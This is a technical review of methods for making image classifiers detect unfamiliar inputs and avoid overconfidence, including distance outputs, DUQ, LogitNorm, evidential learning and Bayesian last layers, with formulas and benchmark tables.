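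Adding ‖h‖² to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it makes the logits of the known classes linear and the "none" logit ‖h‖² − λ. The "none" logit then has the same form as PreLoad's extra class, which uses squared features, with every weight set to 1. LeNet-5's loss included this class 25 years earlier and required no outliers.

Designers nevertheless abandoned the layer. LeNet-5 needed several tricks, tuned to handwritten digits, to keep its gradients from vanishing. A softmax output trained faster and was slightly more accurate.

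### Linear and distance scores compared

Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, tested all four combinations of score and probability function: linear scores and plain distances, each with softmax and with one-vs-rest outputs. Their one-vs-rest output for a distance d is

p = 2 / (1 + exp(d))

It equals 1 at the centre, 0.54 at a distance of 1 and 0.013 at a distance of 5. (The printed formula has −d in place of d, which would give values above 1.)

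They first trained small networks on ten clusters of points in a plane. With softmax over distances, confidence was uniform across unbounded regions separated by class borders. With one-vs-rest outputs over distances, confidence was high only around the clusters.

The learned centres also differed between the two losses. Under softmax, a centre only has to be closer to its own class's feature vectors than the other centres are, so it can lie well away from them. The one-vs-rest loss rewards a distance of zero, and its centres ended up near the middle of their classes.

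The combination of distances and one-vs-rest outputs gave the best calibration on blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs. On a language task with 150 kinds of request, it lowered calibration error on familiar sentences from 0.079 to 0.052, though accuracy also fell, from 90.2% to 88.9%. But the combination was the worst of the four at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The table gives the AUROC.

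| Training set and unfamiliar images | Softmax, linear | Softmax, distance | One-vs-rest, linear | One-vs-rest, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.733 | 0.748 | 0.845 | 0.681 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.703 | 0.826 | 0.893 | 0.619 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.802 | 0.767 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.642 | 0.674 | 0.670 | 0.597 |

Padhy and colleagues explain that this network has low confidence on the familiar images it mislabels as well as on unfamiliar ones. AUROC penalises this overlap because it measures only how well confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. But low confidence on both helps a user who wants to avoid all wrong labels. When the researchers mixed familiar and unfamiliar images and measured accuracy above various confidence thresholds, the one-vs-rest networks were more accurate than softmax networks.

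The strong result for linear one-vs-rest outputs on CIFAR-10 is partly due to a weak baseline. Hein and colleagues' ordinary softmax network reached an AUROC of 0.856 on CIFAR-100, higher than any of the four networks here. On the networks trained on CIFAR-100, linear one-vs-rest outputs gained at most 0.03 over softmax.

Distance outputs were also hard to scale. On ImageNet, linear one-vs-rest outputs matched softmax's accuracy, but the distance version did not. Padhy and colleagues suspect the large number of classes is the reason. Even a batch of 4,096 images contains only about four per class, which gives poor information about where each class's centre should go.

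### Rejecting by distance alone

Habib Zadeh and colleagues avoided probabilities during training. Their network computes a distance d_k for each class, and its loss on an example of class y is

d_y + sum of max(0, λ − d_j) over all other classes j

The loss pulls each feature vector towards the centre of its own class and pushes it away from any other centre closer than λ. The distances enter the loss directly, not through an exponential, so the gradient does not vanish for an example that starts far from its centre. At test time, the network rejects an input if its distance to the nearest centre exceeds a threshold.

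On two-dimensional data with three classes, an ordinary network with a confidence threshold of 0.9 rejected only strips along the borders between classes. The distance network, with the same kind of hidden layer, rejected large regions without data. On MNIST, the distance network reached 99.22% accuracy without rejection, compared with 99.06% for an ordinary network, so the distance layer did not reduce accuracy there.

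The region that such a network accepts can still be unbounded. Some versions reduce the ten features to a smaller list of numbers for each class before measuring distance, and the most accurate version kept two. A feature vector can then move any distance in the other eight directions without changing its distance to that class. Versions that used all ten features directly reached at most 98.6% accuracy.

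Habib Zadeh and colleagues tested rejection only on adversarial digits, so they provide no figures for unfamiliar images, and their results on the attacks were mixed. When the distance network was trained without added noise and set to 98% accuracy, an iterative attack could make it choose an average of 3.9 of the nine wrong digits per image, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary network. However, the attack had to change the images more to fool the distance network.

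### DUQ

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, brought distance outputs to larger networks with a design called DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification). Its output for class c is

K_c = exp(−‖W_c h − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

Here W_c is the class's learned matrix, e_c is its centre, n is the number of entries in the centre, and σ sets the width of the bell. With their usual setting of σ = 0.1, an output is 0.61 when the entries of W_c h typically differ from the centre by 0.1, and 0.01 when they differ by 0.3. The network predicts the class with the highest output and uses that output as its confidence.

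Training uses the one-vs-rest loss. To keep the centres stable, training sets each one to a running average of its class's transformed feature vectors instead of adjusting it by gradient descent. A new batch typically changes a centre by 0.1% to 1%.

Nothing in this loss stops the hidden layers from giving an unfamiliar input familiar features, so van Amersfoort and colleagues added a penalty:

λ × (‖gradient of K₁ + … + K_C with respect to the input‖² − 1)²

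Here C is the number of classes. The penalty is high when the outputs change too fast or hardly at all as the input changes. On a dataset of two interlocking crescents, DUQ was confident only near the data. Without the penalty, or with one that applied only to fast changes, it was also confident in areas that extended far from the crescents. Gaussian processes, an older distance-based method, can also limit confidence to areas near the data.

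The results on images separate the effect of the output layer from that of the penalty. The table gives the AUROC.

| Network | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| DUQ without the penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with the penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |

The distance output accounted for nearly all of the gain on clothing images. It made the result worse on photographs, but the penalty, which acts on the hidden layers, improved the result by more than the distance output had worsened it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that photographs of one class vary so much that training pushes the network to collapse many different inputs onto the class's centre.

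The penalty also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2%, and a pass through the training data took 103 seconds instead of 27. At test time, DUQ was only 25% slower than one softmax network and about four times as fast as the ensemble.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to DUQ. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, trained it and many other methods on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network. DUQ's AUROC was 0.857 on near-OOD images and 0.902 on far-OOD images, slightly below the ordinary network's 0.872 and 0.912.

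DUQ can also be hard to train. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with a larger network did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until the researchers replaced the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. Even then, the AUROC on house numbers averaged 0.887, with an error bar of 0.063.

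Another experiment by Hofman and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They repeatedly retrained networks to recognize 26 letters from a few numerical measurements, adding examples each time. An ordinary network given randomly chosen examples averaged 93% accuracy, while DUQ, given examples selected using its own uncertainty estimates, averaged 20%. On CIFAR-10, DUQ did slightly better than the ordinary network in a similar test, so the problem depends on the data and settings.

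### When the features discard what is unusual

Distance in feature space reflects only the information that the features preserve. Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that usually lie within a few units of zero. The label depends only on the sign of x₁, so the best classifier ignores x₂. An input of (1, 1000) is far from all the training data, but it may have the same feature vector as (1, 0). If it does, a distance-based output will accept it.

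Whether this is a mistake depends on what x₂ measures. A value of 1,000 should trigger a warning if x₂ is a patient's blood test result, but ignoring it is fine if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet. The network can't learn the difference from the training labels, and forcing it to stay sensitive to every feature may make it classify less accurately.

DUQ's penalty addresses this only in part, as van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge. At each image, the gradient is a single direction in the input space. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the penalty does not require the outputs to change with small changes in the 3,071 directions at right angles to the gradient. The researchers cannot fully explain why the penalty works as well as it does.

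A stronger requirement would be that the feature map f is bi-Lipschitz, which means that there are positive constants m and M such that

m‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ M‖x − y‖

for any two inputs x and y. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, because different inputs must have different feature vectors. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds a network with this property and puts it in DUQ in place of the gradient penalty.

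The bi-Lipschitz guarantee requires at least as many features as inputs, because no continuous function can map 3,072 independent pixel values to 512 features without giving some different images the same features. It also requires the network to preserve differences in lighting and background that have nothing to do with the class, so an image can lie far from a centre just because someone took the photograph at dusk.

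### Several layers of radial units

The hidden layers could also consist of radial units. Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025) found in *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* that simply stacking such layers brings overgeneralization back. Each layer outputs weighted sums of its units' bell-shaped responses, so an input far from every centre produces a list of zeros. During training, the network learns to use fewer centres by mapping one class to zeros too, and the next layer then places a centre at zero to recognise that class. Every unfamiliar input also produces zeros, so it gets that class's label with high confidence.

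To prevent this, Khanna and colleagues pass a second number, which they call the depression, from layer to layer. It starts at 1. Each layer multiplies it by 1.05, caps it at 1, and multiplies all the layer's bells by the result. The largest product becomes the new depression. In a four-layer network, if an input's best match in the first layer is 0.01, its final output can't exceed about 0.012, however well it matches in later layers. A familiar input with matches of 0.95 loses little, because the factor of 1.05 nearly restores the depression to 1 at each layer.

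The first version of this mechanism failed because the network learned a few extremely wide bells that responded to everything. Khanna and colleagues therefore reduced the height of wide bells. Repeated multiplication by numbers below 1 also shrinks the gradients, so deep versions are hard to train. A four-layer network trained directly on MNIST pixels reached just over 97.5% accuracy and separated digits from clothing and from Japanese characters with an AUROC of 0.95.

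For photographs, the radial layers served only as a classifier on top of existing networks, which received no further training. With features from a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the design had an AUROC of 0.743 on OpenOOD v1.5's near-OOD images and 0.866 on its far-OOD images. Methods that the benchmark applies to already trained networks averaged 0.711 and 0.854, and the best results among them were 0.782 and 0.957. The design's accuracy was 70.7%, well below the benchmark's 76.2%.

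The results were much better with features from DINOv2, a large vision model trained on images without class labels. The table compares the AUROC of several scores on those features. GEN is computed from the softmax probabilities. SHE measures the distance to a stored pattern for each class, and RMDS compares the distance to the nearest class with the distance to the training data as a whole.

| Score on DINOv2 features | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
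|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.867 | 0.903 | 0.678 | 0.730 |
| GEN | 0.970 | 0.979 | 0.702 | 0.752 |
| Multi-layer radial network | 0.960 | 0.976 | 0.788 | 0.926 |
| SHE, plain distance | 0.976 | 0.987 | 0.836 | 0.941 |
| RMDS | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.838 | 0.963 |

The radial network beat softmax confidence in every test, and its accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of softmax's on each dataset. Khanna and colleagues conclude that radial layers are inherently better than linear ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

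Rounding may account for part of the gap. The supplement to *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* reports a false-positive rate of exactly 100% for softmax confidence in 14 of 16 tests, with no variation between runs, although its AUROC was well above chance. This is probably because many confidences were so close to 1 that the computer stored them as exactly 1, and no threshold can separate tied values. The radial network uses the logarithms of its outputs, which avoids such ties.

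Another experiment supports the conclusion better. Khanna and colleagues trained one to four layers on features from CLIP, a model that matches images to text. As they added layers, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell for the ReLU network, while the radial network's AUROC rose slightly. The extra ReLU layers may discard differences that were present in the CLIP features.

The two distance scores at the bottom of the table did better still, and they need no radial output layer. They measure how far an image's feature vector lies from those of the training images, and an ordinary classifier can supply the label. Distance is therefore useful when the features preserve what is unusual about an image, whether or not the output layer uses distance to classify. DINOv2 was also trained on far more images than CIFAR-10 or ImageNet contains, so it may have already learned to represent many of the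 kinds of test images that were unfamiliar to the classifier.

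## Do normalised scores or uncertainty estimates in the last layer help?

Normalised scores and uncertainty estimates help with different parts of the problem. Training on normalised logits makes unfamiliar photographs much easier to detect. Treating the last layer's weights as uncertain keeps confidence below 1 for inputs far from the training data. Outputs that give an amount of "evidence" for each class can rank inputs by familiarity, but the size of their uncertainty estimates depends largely on a training setting.

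### Scores that ignore length

An ordinary logit, leaving out the bias, is ‖w_k‖ × ‖h‖ × cos θ_k, where θ_k is the angle between the class's weight vector w_k and the feature vector h. A cosine output drops both lengths and keeps

z_k = s × cos θ_k

where s is a scale. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so two logits can differ by at most 2s. With K classes, this caps the confidence:

confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) e^(−2s))

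With ten classes, the cap on confidence is 0.45 for s = 1 and 0.99999998 for s = 10. A low cap also applies to familiar inputs. If one class has a cosine of 0.9 and the other nine have 0.1, the confidence is only 0.20 for s = 1, but 0.997 for s = 10. A scale s large enough to give familiar inputs high confidence therefore also allows high confidence on unfamiliar ones.

The feature vectors (0.03, 0.04), (3, 4) and (300, 400) point in the same direction, so a cosine output gives them identical probabilities. As an input moves far along a ray, the direction of a ReLU network's feature vector usually settles, so the confidence levels off instead of rising to 1. But an input that barely activates the features can get the same confidence as one that activates them strongly.

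### LogitNorm

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, normalise the logits instead, and only during training. Their loss, LogitNorm, divides the logits by their length ‖z‖ and a temperature τ before applying softmax:

loss = −log [ exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σ exp(z_k / (τ‖z‖)) ]

Here y is the correct class. LogitNorm prevents training from lowering the loss on correctly classified examples just by scaling up their logits. With τ = 1, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.49, and so do logits of 20, 10 and 0.

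Wei and colleagues prove that the loss cannot fall below log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−2/τ)), which is equivalent to the cosine cap with s = 1/τ. But this cap cannot explain their results, because they set τ to 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which puts the cap within 10⁻²⁰ of 1. At test time they also apply softmax to the raw logits, where the cap does not hold. The ReLU theorem still applies to those logits, so confidence can approach 1 far from the data.

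The important change is in the length of the raw logits. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the table gives the average logit length and the FPR95 averaged over six unfamiliar datasets. It also gives the highest confidence that ten logits of each length can produce, which is 1/(1 + 9e^(−1.054L)) for length L.

| Training loss | Length, familiar | Length, house numbers | Highest possible confidence, familiar | Highest possible confidence, house numbers | FPR95 |
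|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.80 | 10.91 | 0.99999 | 0.9999 | 49.5% |
| Ordinary plus a penalty on length | 1.90 | 1.74 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 57.6% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 15.7% |

The penalty shortened the logit vectors of all images alike, which lowered confidence without improving detection. With LogitNorm, the logit vectors of familiar images were three times as long as those of images of house numbers, compared with 1.2 times for ordinary training.

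The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the average FPR95 fell from 79.8% to 58.5%. On one of the six datasets, photographs of places, FPR95 barely changed (81.1% to 80.2%). On both CIFAR datasets, accuracy stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of the ordinary network's. Wei and colleagues also compared LogitNorm with Generalized ODIN, a cosine design that uses the largest cosine as its score. Generalized ODIN had an FPR95 of 25.2% on CIFAR-10.

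The raw confidences are far too low to use as probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error rose from 3.2% to 67.0%. Accuracy was 94.7%, so average confidence must have been about 0.28. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.4%, slightly below the ordinary network's error after the same correction, but it also raises confidence on unfamiliar images. For example, rescaling that raises the 0.35 in the table to 0.95 also raises the 0.16 to 0.38.

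### What length says about familiarity

The length of the feature vector helps identify unfamiliar images because they tend to activate a network's features less strongly. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) found that length alone worked very well as a score for rejecting unknown classes. Softmax did noticeably worse than the raw logits because it cancels some of the information about length, and a cosine score discards all of it.

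The length of the logit vector can also mislead. *COSTARR* (2025) discusses the "familiarity hypothesis", which holds that scores based on logits reject an unknown image when it lacks familiar features, but fail when it has unexpected ones. A fooling image that repeats one familiar pattern many times could therefore produce a long logit vector.

LogitNorm may also damage the features. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found that it concentrated most of the variation between feature vectors in a few directions. They blame the division by the logit vector's length, which they treat as a measure of the feature vector's distance from the origin. Their proof that the two vectors have roughly proportional lengths fails when there are more features than classes, because the features can then change without changing the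 logits. However, their measurements on four datasets support the proportionality.

Their alternative, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the feature vector's average distance to the borders between the predicted class c and the others:

D(h) = average of |z_c − z_j| / ‖w_c − w_j‖ over all other classes j

This does not suit problems with only two classes, because dividing the gap between the logits by D(h) then always gives ‖w₁ − w₂‖ or its negative. The loss therefore depends on which side of the border an example is on, but not on its distance from the border.

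Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each loss and used softmax confidence as the score.

| Training loss | AUROC, near | FPR95, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.760 | 65.7% | 0.852 | 51.5% |
| LogitNorm | 0.746 | 68.6% | 0.915 | 31.3% |
| ELogitNorm | 0.769 | 64.5% | 0.932 | 27.7% |

Both normalised losses helped a lot with far-OOD images but hardly at all with near-OOD images. On the harder of the two near-OOD datasets, the ordinary network had the highest AUROC (0.721, against 0.675 for LogitNorm and 0.705 for ELogitNorm). An unfamiliar object that closely resembles a known class activates many of the same features, so its logit vector is not necessarily short.

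### Reporting the amount of evidence

Equal softmax probabilities can mean that an image fits several classes or that it fits none. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, designed an output layer that distinguishes the two. For each class, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_k, which is zero or more. With K classes, the probabilities and the overall uncertainty u are

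α_k = e_k + 1,  S = α₁ + … + α_K,  p_k = α_k / S,  u = K / S

The numbers α₁ to α_K define a Dirichlet distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. With no evidence, every list is equally plausible. More evidence concentrates the distribution around the average list, p₁ to p_K. The table shows examples with ten classes.

| Evidence | S | Highest class probability | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|
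| None | 10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 20 for each of two classes | 50 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| 40 for one class | 50 | 0.82 | 0.2 |
| 4,000 for one class | 4,010 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The network can therefore assign low uncertainty u to a photograph of both a cat and a dog while still splitting the probability between the two classes.

For each training example, the main part of the loss is

Σ (y_k − p_k)² + Σ p_k(1 − p_k) / (S + 1)

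where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first sum measures the error of the average probabilities, and the second measures how widely the Dirichlet distribution spreads around them. With ten classes, this loss falls from 0.98 with no evidence to 0.042 with 40 units for the correct class, and to 0.0006 with 400.

A second term discourages evidence for wrong classes. It removes the correct class's evidence and measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the remaining Dirichlet distribution from the flat one. The term's weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data.

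Both terms apply only to training examples, so neither directly requires low evidence elsewhere. Sensoy and colleagues compute the evidence with ReLU units, which makes it piecewise linear in a ReLU network. Far along a ray, each class's evidence therefore stays constant or keeps growing. If it grows for even one class, u tends to 0, although it should be high for an input far from the data. For example, suppose one class has evidence 2t at position t along the ray and the others have none. Then u is 0.2 at t = 20 and 0.002 at t = 2,000.

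The original tests used inputs much closer to the training data. Sensoy and colleagues rotated an image of the digit 1. An ordinary network classified it with high confidence as a 2 at rotations of 60° to 100° and as a 5 at 110° to 130°, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50°. Evidential networks also gave flatter probabilities than five alternatives, including dropout and an ensemble, when networks trained on digits were shown letters and when networks trained on five CIFAR-10 classes were shown the other five. On the classes used for training, the evidential network's accuracy was 99.3% for digits and 83% for CIFAR-10, compared with 99.4% and 76% for the ordinary network.

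### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence of 40 sounds like a count of 40 similar training examples, but the training loss does not count examples. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, showed that several evidential methods have essentially the same loss, which pulls the Dirichlet distribution towards a fixed target. For the most common type, the target is

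α_k = 1 + P(k | x) / λ

where P(k | x) is the true probability of class k for input x and λ is the weight of the term that favours a flat distribution. The number of training examples does not appear in it. For an input that certainly belongs to one of ten classes, perfect training gives these results:

| λ | Target evidence for the class | Class probability | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
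| 0.01 | 100 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.991 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.9991 | 0.001 |

Uncertainty due to a lack of data should shrink as data accumulates. Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on datasets of increasing size and found that accuracy rose while this uncertainty stayed almost constant.

Their analysis does not exactly fit Sensoy and colleagues' loss, because they assume that the KL term also penalises evidence for the correct class, which the original term exempts. If an example has an unambiguous label, more evidence for the correct class always lowers the original loss, so that evidence has no finite target. The reported uncertainty then depends partly on how long training lasts, so it still does not reflect a count of examples.

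Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, tested the uncertainty estimates of evidential networks on generated two-class data. The data had one input x between 0 and 0.5, and the true probability of the first class was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). To measure how much predictions depend on the training sample, they trained an ordinary network on each of 100 fresh datasets and recorded the spread of predictions across these networks. They then trained evidential networks of the same design on one dataset and compared the spread these networks predicted with the measured spread.

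Without a penalty on evidence, one common version estimated almost no uncertainty, and its evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. A penalty widened the range, but it still differed substantially from the true spread, especially for x above 0.5, where there were no training data. Jürgens and colleagues tried six penalty weights from 0 to 0.5, and none gave a close match. They compare the penalty to a budget because it fixes the total uncertainty over the training examples, regardless of the correct amount.

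Both papers acknowledge that evidential outputs may still be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, despite these results. Detection requires only that unfamiliar inputs get higher uncertainty than familiar ones. Shen and colleagues found that smaller values of λ always improved detection on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the network works like an energy-based detector, which scores inputs by the sum of their exponentiated logits. The numbers do not support the statistical interpretation that the Dirichlet distribution adds.

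### Replies and repairs

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) defends high uncertainty away from the training data as an intended result of the flat starting distribution and the KL term. This reasonably explains the design's aim, but it doesn't answer the criticism about the size of the uncertainty. The KL term also acts only on training examples, so whether evidence is low elsewhere depends on how the network extrapolates.

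Some output layers estimate how densely each class's training examples fill the feature space and make the evidence for that class proportional to the density. The evidence therefore approaches zero far from the training examples. Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage from this on photographs. They attribute the result to the density models, which can perform poorly with even a moderate number of features.

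Their remedy is to train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This spread comes from actual disagreement between the networks, and in their tests it shrank as the data grew. This method and an earlier one that copies an ordinary ensemble detected unfamiliar images better than standard evidential networks, especially on CIFAR-100. Training the extra networks takes more computing, but only one network runs at test time. *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly runs an evidential network repeatedly with random units switched off and calculates a Dirichlet distribution from the varying predictions.

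Standard evidential training still needs tuning for each dataset. In a 2026 software library, Hofman and colleagues chose a KL weight of 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet. An uncertainty of 0.2 is therefore unlikely to mean the same thing in networks trained on the two datasets.

### Uncertain weights in the last layer

A Bayesian last layer uses a range of plausible values for the output weights and single values for all other weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that this is enough to keep the confidence of two-class ReLU networks from approaching 1 on inputs far from the training data.

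With two classes, a single logit w · h is enough, and its sigmoid is the probability of the first class. Suppose the plausible weights follow a bell curve with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The logit then has mean μ · h and variance hᵀΣh, and averaging the sigmoid over the plausible weights gives approximately

p = sigmoid( μ · h / √(1 + (π/8) hᵀΣh) )

Far along a ray, the feature vector is roughly a fixed vector d multiplied by a growing number t. The logit's mean is then t(μ · d), and its variance is t² dᵀΣd. The variance grows with the square of the distance, so its square root grows at the same rate as the mean. For large t, the two cancel:

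p → sigmoid( μ · d / √((π/8) dᵀΣd) )

This limit is below 1 but equals one half only if μ · d = 0. Far from the data, each plausible weight vector still gives one class a probability close to 1. The average confidence therefore approaches the share of weight vectors that produce the majority prediction, which can be anywhere from one half to almost 1.

The table shows the approximate confidence when the logit's mean is t. The last column adds 0.01t³ to a variance of 0.1t².

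| t | Fixed weights | Variance 0.1t² | Variance t² | Variance 0.1t² + 0.01t³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.700 | 0.727 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.989 | 0.829 | 0.966 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.831 | 0.821 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.831 | 0.540 |

With a variance of 0.1t², the network is still more confident at t = 10,000 than at t = 1.

Kristiadi and colleagues estimate Σ with a Laplace approximation, which they can add to an already trained network. It keeps the trained weights as the mean and derives Σ from how sharply the training loss curves around them. If changing the weights in some direction hardly raises the loss, the variance in that direction is large. With two classes, the predicted labels stay the same, because the correction shrinks the logit without changing its sign.

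The method has one setting, the variance that the weights are assumed to have before training. Raising it lowers confidence on inputs far from the training data, but also on familiar ones. Kristiadi and colleagues chose it using familiar images and uniform noise, so the method uses artificial outliers, but only to set this variance.

In tests of two-class networks on noise images multiplied by 100, mean confidence on the noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6% for a pair of CIFAR-10 classes, and the AUROC rose from 0.113 to 0.995. Confidence on familiar images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4% for the CIFAR-10 pair and from 99.9% to 79.4% for a pair of digits. The digit classifier is almost always right, so 79.4% is far too low.

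The theorem covers only two-class problems, and results with more classes varied. The table gives mean confidence on noise inputs scaled up by a factor of 2,000. The last column is for networks with a Laplace approximation applied to every layer.

| Training set | Ordinary | Last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
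| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

On MNIST, the last-layer method had almost no effect, and the network remained more confident about the noise than about real digits (98.4%). On the other three datasets, the method did better than the much slower all-layer version. Classifying the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.7 seconds with the last-layer method, 1.2 seconds with the ordinary network and 151 seconds with the all-layer version.

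The gains on valid images were small. The last-layer method raised the AUROC against house numbers from 0.958 to 0.964 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.788 to 0.804 for CIFAR-100. It raised the digit classifier's AUROC against handwritten letters from 0.892 to 0.920.

### Variance that grows with the cube of the distance

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, by the same three researchers, corrects the non-uniform limit. If the variance grows with the cube of the distance, its square root overtakes the mean, and the probabilities become equal. The last column of the earlier table shows this effect, with confidence falling to 0.540.

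They get the cubic growth by adding infinitely many random ReLU features. Suppose the features switch on at evenly spaced points c along an axis, and each has an independent random weight with mean zero. At position x, a feature that has already switched on has the value x − c and contributes variance in proportion to (x − c)². Adding up the contributions from 0 to x gives

∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = x³/3

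With a finite number of features, none are left to switch on beyond the last one, so the growth becomes quadratic again. The infinite version needs no extra training, because a formula gives the total variance. The features have random weights with mean zero, so they add uncertainty without changing the average logits. They add almost no uncertainty near the origin, so the method centres and scales the data to lie there.

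This proves that confidence tends to 1/K for any number of classes K, assuming the usual approximations for averaging over weights. The researchers added the same kind of variance to the hidden layers' outputs so that it would affect nearer inputs too. The table gives FPR95 averaged over five unfamiliar datasets. One version sets the amount of variance using only familiar images, and the other also uses smoothed noise.

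| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28.2% | 17.8% | 38.9% | 72.2% |
| Ensemble | 23.0% | 11.3% | 51.0% | 74.7% |
| Bayesian last layer | 24.8% | 15.7% | 29.8% | 69.5% |
| With cubic variance, familiar images | 3.9% | 13.8% | 29.6% | 65.8% |
| With cubic variance, familiar images and noise | 3.6% | 9.6% | 24.2% | 63.0% |

Rashid and colleagues object that this correction is designed for far-away inputs and only secondarily for nearby ones. The CIFAR-10 result supports their objection, since the cubic variance made almost no difference there without noise images, but the large gain on MNIST does not support it. Using noise images also made calibration on familiar images slightly worse, because a single setting per layer has to raise uncertainty for outliers and keep it low for training images close to them.

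### Gaussian processes and SNGP

If the last layer is a Gaussian process, the average logit itself can shrink toward zero for inputs far from the training data. A Gaussian process predicts an input's logit from those of the training examples, giving more weight to similar ones. A common measure of similarity between two feature vectors is exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between them in suitable units.

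Suppose there is a single training example, logits have a variance of 1 before training, and the observed logit has a noise variance of 0.1. At distance r from the example, the predicted logit is proportional to exp(−r²/2), and its variance is 1 − exp(−r²)/1.1.

| Distance r | Predicted logit, relative to r = 0 | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

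The variance levels off at 1, but the logit tends to 0, so a two-class probability still returns to one half. Like radial basis outputs, this method works only if the network gives unfamiliar inputs feature vectors unlike those of the training data.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested deep kernel learning, which trains a Gaussian process together with the hidden layers that supply its features. On noise multiplied by 2,000, mean confidence was 59% for MNIST, where the Bayesian last layer had failed, and between 43% and 57% for the other three datasets. These values are well below the ordinary networks' confidence but still far above that of a uniform prediction. On valid images, the CIFAR-10 network detected house numbers well, with an AUROC of 0.986. The CIFAR-100 network scored only 0.631, compared with 0.788 for the ordinary network.

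The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds a constraint on the hidden layers to keep different inputs apart. Its output layer approximates a Gaussian process with D random features:

φ(h) = √(2/D) × cos(Ah + b)

The matrix A and the vector b are random and fixed. The network learns one set of output weights per class on these features, and a Laplace approximation estimates the variance of those weights. A prediction therefore needs only one pass through the network. The random-feature approximation is imperfect at large distances, because cosines keep oscillating instead of fading to zero. Two distant feature vectors typically have an apparent similarity of about 1/√D, or 0.03 with D = 1,024 random features, when it should be 0.

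The constraint relies on residual blocks, which add a learned change g(x) to their input x. Spectral normalisation limits the factor L by which g can stretch any distance. If L is below 1, a block's outputs satisfy

(1 − L)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (y + g(y))‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖x − y‖

This rules out exact feature collapse, but the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With L = 0.5, ten blocks could still shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size or stretch it by a factor of 58. The guarantee also fails wherever a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, as in most image classifiers.

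## How do the designs compare on natural images?

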